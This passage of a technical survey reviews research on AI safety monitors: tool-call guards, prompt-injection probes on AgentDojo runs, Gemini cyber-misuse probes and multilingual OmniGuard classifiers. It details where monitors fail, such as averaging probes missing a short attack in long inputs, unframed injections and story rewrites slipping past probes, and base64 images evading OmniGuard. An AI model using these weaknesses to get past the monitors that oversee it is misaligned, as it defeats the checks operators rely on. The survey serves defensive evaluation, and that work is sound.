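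They also rewrapped harmless prompts from the security set described above, without changing the requests. The same classifier flagged 72% of them when they were placed inside a JSON value, as in a tool's output. It flagged 38% of the full set in its original form, but the comparison is approximate because they rewrapped only 333 of the 1,472 prompts.

#### Changing only the format

*ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) provides the cleanest test of format. It studies guards that check each tool call before an agent runs it. Most of these guards are trained on calls written in JSON, but coding agents often write the same call as a shell command. The researchers used a program to rewrite each call in a different format, then converted it back to confirm that the tool and arguments were unchanged. The user's request, the history and the correct label also stayed the same.

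The table shows results on 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with prompt injections. Changes are in percentage points.

| Guard | False positive rate with JSON | Change with shell commands | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 | +34.9 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 | 0.0 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 | +6.2 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 | +6.6 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 | 0.0 |
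| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Changing the format alone can therefore make a guard flag far more harmless calls. This happened to four of the five specialized guards, while the general-purpose models and StepGuard hardly changed. TS-Guard's failure is the most informative, because the other three (Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent) normally judge plans or whole trajectories and already did poorly on single steps. TS-Guard's false positive rate rose by 37.8 points on the benchmark closest to its own training data.

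None of the guards in the table missed more AgentDojo attacks in the new format. Instead, false positives rose, as they did when Shire and Kim wrapped harmless prompts in JSON. A test with no harmless items, such as InjecAgent, would not have shown this increase and could even have shown an improvement.

Transfer to agent transcripts can also be strong. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) found that training on conversations about cyberattacks gave 75% of the improvement from training directly on agent transcripts.

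Tool calls have a simple fix that needs no retraining. Demirkiran and Ernstberger wrote a 40-line parser that turns their shell commands back into JSON before they reach the guard, which restores the original verdicts exactly. This works because each command is a direct translation of one tool call. The parser would not work on arbitrary code, where a single script may combine several actions or build its arguments as it runs.

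## Prompt-injection probes on agent runs: learning the layout instead of the attack

Demirkiran and Ernstberger changed only how a tool call was written. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, instead replaced the injected text with harmless text and kept the rest of the conversation the same. They tested probes that screen the tool outputs an agent reads. Probes with nearly perfect scores on the usual test flagged most of the harmless versions as attacks. Adding harmless versions to the training data removed most of these false alarms, but the improvement carried over only partly to new applications and injection layouts.

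### The runs and the usual test

The runs come from AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an agent works for a fictional user in four applications: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes 97 tasks and 629 security test cases in which an attacker plants instructions in the data the agent reads. Kale and Vishwanath collected about 23,000 runs from each of six open models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-31B.

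The probe scores the model's activations each time the agent is about to respond. Those activations are labeled an attack if the latest tool output contains an injection, whether or not the agent obeys it. The method comes from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which reported AUCs of 0.934 to 0.979 across eight models on applications, attacks and system prompts left out of training.

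This test's weakness is that its harmless moments come from the same runs as the attacks. Suppose an agent is asked to pay a bill. It lists the user's files, opens the bill, which contains an injection, and then makes the payment. The agent responds after the request and after each of the three tool outputs, so the labels are safe, safe, attack, safe. A rule that flags whatever follows the second tool output would be right every time without using the text.

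Kale and Vishwanath measured how well such rules work. A classifier given only the position in the conversation and the text lengths had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98, depending on the model. With position alone, the AUC was 0.80 to 0.86. So even an AUC of 0.98 on this test is weak evidence that a probe detects injections.

As Dong and colleagues enlarged the training set, the gap between the probe's AUC on training data and on left-out data shrank, which they took as a sign that the probe relied less on shortcuts. But this check only detects shortcuts that fail on the left-out data. In every AgentDojo application, injections arrive partway through a run and make a tool output longer, so position and length can remain useful cues.

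The held-out system prompts may also have been less new than intended. Kale and Vishwanath found that the released code names four system prompts but defines only one, and that AgentDojo substitutes the default for the other three. If Dong and colleagues ran the same code, their "unseen" prompts were identical to the training prompts. However, the released file may be incomplete.

### Five versions of one moment

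To find out what the probes respond to, Kale and Vishwanath compared five versions of the same moment in a run. In the following invented example, a user asks when a library book is due, and the agent opens a file of notes.

| Case | What the file contains | Should the probe flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | The due date, then a framed notice, supposedly from the user, telling the assistant to rename the calendar "Blue" | Yes |
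| Plain-text attack | The due date, then the request to rename the calendar, without the frame | Yes |
| Clean twin | The due date only | No |
| Harmless look-alike | The due date, then the same frame around news that the reading group has moved to Friday | No |
| Harmless instruction | The due date, then a sentence asking the reader to return the book with its dust jacket | No |

The clean twin comes from a separate run of the same task without an attacker, so a probe that flags it can't be responding to an injection. A probe that flags the look-alike is probably responding to the frame. For four of the models, the researchers checked how closely the clean twin matched the attacked prompt by inserting the injection into the clean run. This reproduced the attacked prompt token for token in 85% to 89% of pairs.

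The table gives medians over the six models. The first three columns show false alarms at the default threshold of 0.5. The last column is the AUC for telling real attacks from their clean twins.

| Probe | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Plain-text attacks caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Familiar applications* | | | | | |
| Standard probe | 80% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 0.87 |
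| New classifier, standard data | 59% | 95% | 81% | 97% | 0.92 |
| New classifier, matched negatives | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% | 0.98 |
| *New applications* | | | | | |
| Standard probe | 70% | 94% | 82% | 95% | 0.90 |
| New classifier, standard data | 39% | 81% | 58% | 89% | 0.91 |
| New classifier, matched negatives | 6% | 10% | 15% | 58% | 0.92 |

In familiar applications, the standard probe flagged 80% of clean twins and 98% of look-alikes. It also caught 98% of plain-text attacks, but that is less impressive because it flagged most harmless text at the same point in the run.

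The new probe differs from the standard one in its training data and its classifier, a logistic regression fitted with different settings. Changing the classifier alone lowered false alarms on clean twins from 80% to 59%, and changing the data as well lowered them to 17%. For look-alikes, nearly all the improvement came from the data.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) provides some independent support. The study compared 2,000 injections with 1,000 harmless controls in the same prompt template. An adapted version of the probe from Dong and colleagues had an AUC of 0.836 on a Qwen model and 0.683 on a Gemma model, well below the original results. Some of this drop may come from adapting the method or from the attacks, some of which Gupta and Tembey rewrote to be more effective.

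### What each kind of training example repairs

Matched negatives are harmless training examples that share an attack's surface features, such as its position or frame. Kale and Vishwanath added clean twins and look-alikes, along with the remaining moments of the clean runs and some plain-text attacks. Together, these additions came to only about a tenth of the standard training set.

In the bill-paying example, the clean run adds four moments labeled safe. The moment after the second tool output is now labeled an attack in one run and safe in the other, so position no longer predicts the label. Length still predicts it, because the injection makes the file longer. A look-alike is also long and has the same frame, so adding one makes length and the frame less reliable as cues.

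The researchers tested the additions separately, using the new classifier. The figures are medians for familiar applications. The first row differs slightly from the previous table because the probe takes its activations from a different layer.

| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Plain-text attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard data | 57% | 96% | 85% | 96% |
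| + clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% | 80% | 97% |
| + clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% | 95% |
| + look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% | 94% |
| + plain-text attacks | 64% | 96% | 87% | 97% |
| + clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% | 92% |
| + all additions | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% |

Clean twins helped far more than the same number of clean moments from other points in the runs, but they barely reduced false alarms on look-alikes. Adding look-alikes removed most of those false alarms and also reduced them on harmless instructions, which were not in the training data. Adding plain-text attacks alone did little. Combined with the other additions, they raised detection of plain-text attacks by a few points but also caused more false alarms on harmless instructions.

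Even with all the additions, the probe flagged a third of harmless instructions in familiar applications, and more than half on Gemma. This is a serious limit because real inboxes are full of requests from one person to another. A plain-text attack and a harmless instruction can differ in little more than who is being addressed.

A single word can have a similar effect to the frame. Li and colleagues found that inserting one word common in attacks made defended models refuse 40% to 50% more often, while matched control words did not.

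*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) uses matched examples on a much larger scale. Wu and Wei built six safety datasets, each with up to a million labels, from pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. They did this partly because probes on some public datasets had nearly reached their maximum score after 32 labels. In their prompt-injection dataset, a harmful and a harmless request appear in the same email, web page or tool output.

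However, Wu and Wei label examples by whether the hidden request is harmful. A hidden request to rename a calendar would be safe under their rule but an attack under Kale and Vishwanath's. Combining the two datasets would therefore require stating in each input which rule applies.

### Transfer to new applications

To test performance on new applications, Kale and Vishwanath trained probes on two of the four applications and tested them on the other two, using every possible pair. False alarms stayed low, at 6% for clean twins and 10% for look-alikes. But the probe with matched negatives caught only 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probe.

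The probe became better at telling plain-text attacks from their clean twins, with its AUC rising from 0.78 to 0.85. But its scores in new applications were lower overall, so fewer harmless items and fewer attacks exceeded the default threshold, which lowered the detection rate.

For the real, framed attacks, the AUC rose only from 0.90 to 0.92. Most of the drop in false alarms in new applications therefore seems to come from flagging less of everything. With the classifier held constant, matched negatives raised the AUC from 0.89 to 0.96 on Gemma but lowered it from 0.92 to 0.89 on Nemotron-Nano.

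Which training data works best in new applications depends on how the operator sets the threshold. The next table shows the median share of attacks caught, counting only attacks the agent obeyed. Each threshold was set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs, either in the training applications or in the application under test.

| Threshold set on | Tested on | Standard probe | New classifier, standard data | New classifier, matched negatives |
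|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training applications | Familiar | 79% | 91% | 95% |
| Training applications | New | 80% | 69% | 82% |
| Application under test | Familiar | 86% | 86% | 94% |
| Application under test | New | 87% | 82% | 74% |

With a threshold set on the new application's own traffic, the standard probe caught more successful attacks than the one with matched negatives. Kale and Vishwanath explain that this threshold is strict enough to exceed the scores of most clean twins, so it hides most of the shortcut's effect. An operator who can collect normal traffic from a new application may therefore gain nothing from matched negatives there. The estimates are rough because each model had 111 to 318 successful attacks in new applications and only 48 to 163 in familiar ones.

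Adding look-alikes also weakened detection in new applications. With only moments from clean runs added, the probe had an AUC of 0.94 and caught 97% of successful attacks at a threshold set on the training applications. With all the additions, its AUC was 0.92 and it caught 82%. However, the probe trained without look-alikes flagged 65% of them at the default threshold, so its better detection came with many more false alarms on framed text.

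Training the probe with matched negatives on three applications and testing it on the fourth gave five of the six models slightly lower AUCs than training on two. Choosing a different layer might help some models more than adding applications. The researchers used a fixed rule that favored middle layers, which left Qwen3.5-9B 0.08 below its best AUC. Its best layers were early ones, as Dong and colleagues also found.

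A missed attack matters less if the agent did not obey it. With thresholds set on the new applications, the agent had obeyed a much smaller share of the missed attacks than of the caught ones on four of the six models. On Qwen3.5-9B, it had obeyed 8% of the missed attacks and 49% of the caught ones. Gupta and Tembey likewise found that their version of this probe separated successful attacks from harmless text better than it separated failed ones. But on gpt-oss and Gemma, the agent obeyed missed and caught attacks at similar rates.

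Transfer to a different benchmark can fail completely. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained detectors to tell from the record of a whole run whether an attacker had taken over the agent. Detectors trained on AgentDrift, a synthetic dataset, had AUCs of 0.47 to 0.52 on AgentDojo, which is chance level. One of these designs reached 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, attacks and labels, so we can't tell from this result which difference mattered most.

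A separate test measured the effect of unfamiliar tools by hiding tool names from the detectors at test time. When detectors recognized fewer than about half of the tool calls, their ranking reversed. One cause was that a network had a special input for unknown tools but had never been trained on it. Randomly hiding tool names during training largely fixed this, and it is an easy precaution for any classifier that will encounter new tools.

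### Transfer between injection layouts

All the look-alikes in Kale and Vishwanath's training data used the same layout, a long message signed with the user's name. The attacks came in six layouts, including a to-do note and an imitation system message. A probe could therefore learn that the layouts other than the signed message always mean an attack.

To check this, the researchers put harmless notices in the to-do and system-message layouts. The table shows how many the new classifier flagged.

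| Layout of the harmless notice | Training data | Familiar applications | New applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| To-do note or system message | Standard | 92% | 69% |
| To-do note or system message | Matched negatives | 49% | 21% |
| Signed message, covered by the added negatives | Matched negatives | 11% | 10% |

In familiar applications, training on harmless examples in one layout cut false alarms in the other two by about half, but they were still more than four times as common there as in the layout those examples covered. The probe also got better at ranking real attacks above harmless look-alikes in the other two layouts. Its AUC rose from 0.85 to 0.94 in familiar applications, but only from 0.81 to 0.85 in new ones.

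The probe's training data included attacks in these two layouts but no harmless examples in them, so the probe could learn to treat the layouts themselves as signs of an attack. The experiment doesn't show how the probe would handle a layout that was missing from the attacks too. Kale and Vishwanath suggest adding harmless look-alikes in every layout. That would be easy for known layouts, but an attacker can invent new ones.

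Varying the layout of the training attacks also helps. The probe caught 51% to 81% of plain-text attacks in new applications when the training attacks used all six layouts, compared with 30% to 55% when they used only the signed message.

In a smaller study, *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested whether probes transfer between the places where an injection can appear. They used a model that operates websites from screenshots and text, and trained the probes on injections in two places and tested them on the third.

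| Tested on | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tool outputs | 0.752 | 0.616–0.887 |
| Text in the page's structure | 0.592 | 0.478–0.717 |
| Visible banners in screenshots | 0.512 | 0.399–0.618 |

A probe trained on text injections did no better than chance at detecting injections in visible banners, though with only 20 test runs the intervals are wide. A probe trained on the banners themselves had an AUC of 0.998, but it couldn't tell malicious banners from matched ones filled with gibberish (AUC 0.489). It had probably learned to detect banner text in general, which would explain the 0.998.

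In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested whether attack detection transfers from short prompts to tool outputs, using released text classifiers instead of probes. One of them, PIGuard, had trained on 53 of 62 attack instructions from InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 in product names returned by a simulated shop's database. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless outputs, PIGuard caught 52% of the outputs containing attacks it had trained on and 56% of those containing the other attacks. Training on an attack's wording in a prompt gave PIGuard no visible advantage when the same wording appeared in a tool output.

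Liu concludes that the form of the training inputs, rather than overlap in attack wording, determines where a detector works. The comparison included only nine unfamiliar attacks, so it could miss a modest benefit from overlap. PIGuard still caught over half of the attacks, so some of what it learned did transfer.

The differences between benchmarks are clearer. PIGuard was trained on full emails, tables and code answers from BIPIA, and it caught 95% of new attacks in BIPIA but only 2% in AgentDojo. Horizon-Labs, the best of Liu's 15 classifiers on agent data, caught 82% in AgentDojo and all of the attacks in the shop. It was trained on structured tool outputs with planted instructions, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the test attacks. The classifiers also have different base models, so the training format may not explain the whole gap.

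### The same data in a text-only filter

Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple filter that counts words and word pairs in the latest tool output and has no access to the position in the conversation. Trained on the standard data, it still flagged 81% of look-alikes and 51% of clean twins in familiar applications. The standard data comes only from attacked runs, so the documents that carry injections rarely appear without them. The filter may have learned to treat ordinary words in those documents as signs of an attack.

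With matched negatives, the filter flagged 4% of look-alikes and 8% of clean twins. In familiar applications, it distinguished real attacks from clean twins slightly better than the probe did (AUC 0.99 versus 0.98). Because the filter only counts words, this result suggests that AgentDojo's fixed attack phrases are easy to recognize and that the benchmark is a weak test of whether probes detect anything beyond wording.

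The probe was better at catching plain-text attacks. At the default threshold, the filter's median detection rate for these attacks in new applications was zero. The probe's threshold also transferred better to new applications. With a threshold set on the training applications, the probe caught 82% of successful attacks in new applications and the filter caught 38%. With a threshold set on the new application itself, the filter caught 87% and the probe 74%.

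### Attackers who adapt

Kale and Vishwanath did not test attackers who adapt to the probe. Dong and colleagues had a language model rewrite injections until they fooled the agent, and their probes still had AUCs of at least 0.99 on the two models tested. The search did not use the probes' scores, so this result shows that an attack can fool an agent without evading the probe, but not how well a probe would resist someone trying to do both. Such an attacker could start by dropping the frame, since the probe with matched negatives already misses 42% of plain-text attacks in new applications at the default threshold.

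## Probes across context lengths, languages and media: Gemini and OmniGuard

Kale and Vishwanath tested probes on new applications and layouts, but a probe in a real product also has to handle inputs far longer than its training examples, other languages, images and speech. Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini missed most attacks in long inputs until researchers changed how the probes combined the scores of individual tokens. OmniGuard, from the University of Washington and Microsoft, relies on a layer of the main model where the same content has similar activations in different languages.

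### The Gemini probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is difficult because harmful requests resemble questions from security workers and students. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work.

The training set had 3,175 items: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. It contained no long inputs. The main tests were:

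- **Long inputs.** The team added code from public repositories to short requests. The harmless inputs averaged over 900,000 tokens, while the short attacks had fewer than 10,000.
- **Multi-turn conversations.** These begin with harmless or ambiguous questions and become openly malicious. Harmless versions discuss security without ever doing so.
- **Known jailbreaks.** The team applied published techniques, such as adding a suffix, to short attacks.
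- **Adaptive red teaming.** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack as part of a story.

### How averaging hides a short attack

The simplest probe computes a score sⱼ for each token and averages the scores over all n tokens:

f = (1/n) Σⱼ sⱼ.

Suppose a harmful token scores 5, a harmless one scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt whose average score is above 0. A 100-token prompt containing a 20-token attack averages (20 × 5 − 80)/100 = 0.2, so the probe flags it. A million-token prompt containing the same attack averages (100 − 999,980)/1,000,000, or about −1, so the probe misses the attack because the additional harmless tokens outweigh the harmful ones.

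An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight:

f = Σⱼ exp(aⱼ) sⱼ / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ),

where aⱼ measures how relevant token j is. If aⱼ is 5 higher for harmful tokens, each one gets about 148 times the weight of a harmless one. In the 100-token prompt, the attack then has 97% of the total weight and the score is 4.8. In the million-token prompt, it has 0.3% of the weight and the score is again about −1. Short training prompts give the probe little reason to learn larger differences in weight, because these are already enough to detect short attacks.

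Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe has several "heads", which each score the tokens differently. It adds up each head's highest score instead of averaging across tokens. Extra harmless text can't lower this total, but it can raise it by chance. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and tokens are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a 1,000-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt.

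As a compromise, the rolling attention probe computes a weighted average over every run of 10 consecutive tokens and uses the highest one. A 20-token attack fills a whole window, so it still scores 5. If the weights are equal, a window with one harmless token that scores 5 and nine that score −1 averages only −0.4.

### Error rates

The table gives error rates in percent. The team searched through about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve the program's score.

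| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless flagged | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.5 | 5.4 | 75.4 | 14.2 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
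| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 | 3.3 | 44.8 | 5.35 |
| Rolling attention | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 11.5 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| AlphaEvolve design | 9.7 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 32.0 | 6.6 | 27.6 | 2.53 |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 4.9 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 19.7 | 20.6 | 2.04 |

The weighted error mostly measures false alarms on ordinary traffic, which have 88% of the weight. A probe can therefore have an error of 2.64% while missing 42% of rewritten attacks. The paper states a weight of 5 for each kind of missed attack, but its published values match a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, the rolling attention probe's error would be about 4.2% and Gemini Flash's about 3.1%.

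In their table, Kramár and colleagues report a weighted error of 2.50% for one variant of the rolling attention probe, compared with 2.04% for Gemini Flash and 2.21% for Gemini Pro. These figures contradict their statement that the variant outperforms all the language models they tested.

### What architecture fixed

Changing the probe architecture nearly solved the problem with long inputs. When trained without long inputs, the attention probe missed 88% of long attacks, while the rolling attention probe missed 3%. MultiMax missed even fewer, but it flagged 8% of harmless long inputs, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82% of them.

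The reported percentages imply that the 3% was measured on only about 231 long attacks. Each attack was a short request added to unrelated code, which suits a probe that looks for one suspicious window. The test doesn't show whether the probe would detect harm that emerges from many separate steps in an agent's log.

Training on long inputs also worked, cutting the ordinary attention probe's miss rate from 88% to 1.3%, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. The AlphaEvolve design is weaker evidence of transfer from short inputs, because the search used errors on long inputs to choose between designs.

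The new architectures seem to help only when test inputs differ from training inputs. On public text-classification datasets without that difference, an ordinary attention probe had a median AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.979 for the rolling version.

#### Conversations and rewritten attacks

Changing the probe architecture helped less with multi-turn conversations. The rolling attention probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, and the AlphaEvolve design missed 32%. The linear probe with a moving average missed only 5%, but it flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations.

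Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization requires both varied training data and a good architecture. That is plausible, but they tested it directly only for long inputs. They did not train the same probe with and without the 41 multi-turn attacks, so we can't tell how much those examples helped or whether a few hundred more would be enough.

No method came close to solving the rewritten attacks. The name "adaptive red teaming" also overstates the test, because the main results used only a single rewrite. In an earlier version, the attacking model had up to ten turns and learned after each one whether it had evaded the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. The team dropped this version because it worked no better than repeating the first turn.

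The attacking model succeeded on 26% of first attempts with its best instructions. If every request were equally easy to rewrite, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 95% of the time (1 − 0.74¹⁰). Some requests are harder to rewrite, so the true figure would be lower, but the miss rates in the table still understate the risk from a persistent attacker.

### Pairing the probe with Gemini Flash

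The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini Flash, so the combined system uses Flash only when the probe's score falls in an uncertain middle range. It accepts inputs with lower scores and flags those with higher scores. The probe can therefore flag an input by itself, unlike the one in Anthropic's production system.

At the best setting, the pair had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone. Flash handled 8% of inputs at this setting according to the main text, but about 3% according to an appendix. Kramár and colleagues also report that a pair can beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. If all inputs cost the same, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, so the one-fiftieth figure probably refers to a setting that uses Flash less. The confidence intervals for most settings overlap, so the savings are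 much more certain than the improvement in accuracy.

### Probes trained on long agent runs

Training on long inputs doesn't remove every effect of length. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained probes on agent runs of up to 221,000 tokens. They divided each run into chunks, such as one request or one action, and labeled about a million chunks. Detection still got worse as more text preceded a chunk, both for probes and for language models used as classifiers. Later chunks also differ in content, so length may not be the only cause.

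Their best probe is recurrent, meaning it updates a small internal state at each token. They measured AUC only at false positive rates below 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is still chance. On individual chunks, the recurrent probe scored 0.884 and an attention probe scored 0.786. On whole runs, the gap was much smaller, with scores of 0.950 and 0.930.

The labels mattered more than the architecture for locating harm. Training a recurrent probe with one label per run instead of one per chunk lowered its score for finding harmful requests from 0.90 to 0.64.

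Alfano and colleagues also tested transfer in the other direction, from agent runs to lone requests. The recurrent probe scored 0.909 on requests within agent runs and 0.867 on lone requests from a separate benchmark. At a fixed threshold, it caught 95% of the harmful requests in the runs and 79% of the lone ones, but it also flagged fewer harmless requests among the lone ones. Part of the drop in recall therefore comes from the probe's lower outputs on lone requests, which an operator could correct for by lowering the threshold.

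### OmniGuard and the U-Score

In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) studied prompts in different languages and media. (The conference version is titled *MULTIGUARD*, and an unrelated guard described below is also called OmniGuard.) They searched for a layer where the main model already represents these inputs similarly, whereas UniGuard trains the main model to align different formats.

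Their measure, the U-Score, compares English sentences with their translations. For each layer,

U = (1/N) Σᵢ cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − (1/(N(N − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos(eᵢ, lⱼ),

where eᵢ is the average activation over the tokens of English sentence i, lᵢ is the same for its translation, and N is the number of sentences. Cosine similarity (cos) is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

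The subtraction matters because some layers give all sentences similar activations. In one layer, translations might have a similarity of 0.95 and unrelated sentences 0.93, for a U-Score of 0.02. In another, the figures might be 0.80 and 0.45, for a U-Score of 0.35. The second layer better represents what a sentence means regardless of its language, even though its translations are less similar.

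In Llama 3.3 70B, the U-Score was highest at layer 57 of 81. Verma and colleagues trained a small neural network on that layer's activations to label prompts harmful or harmless. They used 2,800 English prompts, translated into about half of a set of 73 "languages". The full set consisted of 53 natural languages and 20 ciphers, such as one that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet.

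Choosing the layer by U-Score seems to have helped. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 73% with layer 57, compared with 64% with layer 10, 68% with layer 75 and 59% with the last layer. But the team tested only these four layers, so the result doesn't show that the layer with the highest U-Score is the most accurate one.

### Transfer between languages

Verma and colleagues report that OmniGuard improves on the "strongest baseline" by 11.57 percentage points for text in many languages. That baseline is PolyGuard, a guard trained on 17 languages, and the gap is an average over 13 benchmarks. But another guard, AegisGuard Defensive, scored higher than PolyGuard on the same average and was only about 5 points behind OmniGuard. The next table shows accuracy by type of language. "Low-resource" languages have little text available for training models.

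| Guard | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | 88.3% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| PolyGuard | 94.5% | 79.2% | 21.3% |
| AegisGuard Defensive | 88.1% | 76.3% | 83.2% |

OmniGuard has a clear advantage only on low-resource languages. PolyGuard did better on high-resource languages and AegisGuard on ciphers.

Accuracy on these benchmarks also mostly measures recall. One of the other guards flagged almost nothing and scored below 1% on nine of the 13 benchmarks, so those nine must contain almost only harmful prompts. On the other four, which also contain harmless text, PolyGuard scored 1 to 3 points higher than OmniGuard.

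The best evidence of transfer comes from languages left out of training. Over seven benchmarks, OmniGuard averaged 82% on these languages and about 88% on the training languages (calculated from the published averages). PolyGuard, after further training on the same languages as OmniGuard, reached 75% on the left-out languages. Some of the new ciphers in this test closely resemble ciphers used in training, so it is easier than a test with entirely new encodings.

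After training on English prompts alone, OmniGuard was about 50% accurate on requests hidden in Python code, which is no better than chance. Fewer than five examples of this format raised its accuracy to nearly 100%. However, the harmful and harmless requests in this test came from different datasets, so OmniGuard may have learned to recognize which dataset a request came from.

#### Harmless prompts that look harmful

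Transfer between languages can look much better when the harmless test prompts are easy to distinguish from harmful ones. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes on English prompts and tested them on translations, first using ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts and then using harmless prompts that resembled harmful requests. The table gives AUCs for probes on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

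| Language | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second model gave similar results. Poor translation could explain part of the drop, especially for Amharic, which had the worst translations. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the Telugu and Vietnamese translations were of similar quality and Vietnamese lost only 0.02.

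These probes were trained only on English, whereas OmniGuard's training languages include Telugu and Swahili. OmniGuard may therefore do better on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but benchmarks made up only of harmful prompts can't test this.

### Images and speech

Verma and colleagues report that OmniGuard averaged 88.3% across 11 image benchmarks, 20.44 points above the 67.9% average for VLMGuard, which they trained on the same data. Most of the gain comes from five sets of images containing disguised text, where OmniGuard averaged 80% and VLMGuard 43%. On the six sets that pair an image with a written question, the averages were 95% and 89%.

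OmniGuard caught only 0.4% of attacks that used images of text in base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. Llama Guard 3 Vision caught 98.8%. The main model that OmniGuard relies on may not interpret such text well enough for its activations to reveal the harm. Llama Guard's score may also come partly from flagging strange text whether or not it is harmful, which can't be ruled out because the results include no false positive rates.

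OmniGuard averaged 93.1% over nine speech benchmarks. Verma and colleagues found no existing audio guard to compare it with. On six benchmarks available as both speech and English text, it averaged 93% on speech and 92% on text. Software generated the speech for these six benchmarks and for training, so the result provides little evidence of how OmniGuard handles noisy recordings or unfamiliar accents.

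These results don't show transfer between media. OmniGuard uses a different main model for each medium (text, images and speech) and a separate classifier trained on examples in that medium. The U-Score shows that images and their captions have similar activations in the chosen layer, but the team never trained a classifier on text and tested it on images.

Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran that kind of test in the other *OmniGuard* paper. They fine-tuned a whole model to judge text, images, video and audio, then repeated the training with one medium left out. The table gives F1 scores.

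| Medium tested | Included in training | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Images | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |

The published averages, 81.8 and 79.4, exclude audio. With all four media, they are 77.5 and 75.8, so leaving a medium out of the safety training lowered the average by less than 2 points. The model had some of this ability before the safety training, since the original version already classified images with an F1 of about 56 on the paper's main image benchmarks. Still, a guard trained to detect harm in three media seems to need little extra training for a fourth, provided the underlying model can already interpret that medium.

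### Length and language affect different steps

The Gemini and OmniGuard results are compatible because they concern different steps in a probe. OmniGuard's U-Score helps choose the layer that supplies the activations. The Gemini architectures change how a probe combines evidence from many tokens. A layer that represents meaning well in every language won't help if the probe then averages a harmful sentence with a million harmless tokens.

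OmniGuard averages activations over the whole prompt, much like the linear probe that missed 99% of long attacks on Gemini, so it would probably also miss a harmful sentence in a long Zulu document, though Verma and colleagues did not test long inputs. An obvious remedy would be to apply its classifier to short windows and use the highest score. The threshold would then need checking on long harmless documents in each language.

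## UniGuard and StepGuard: training one guard on the same case in several formats

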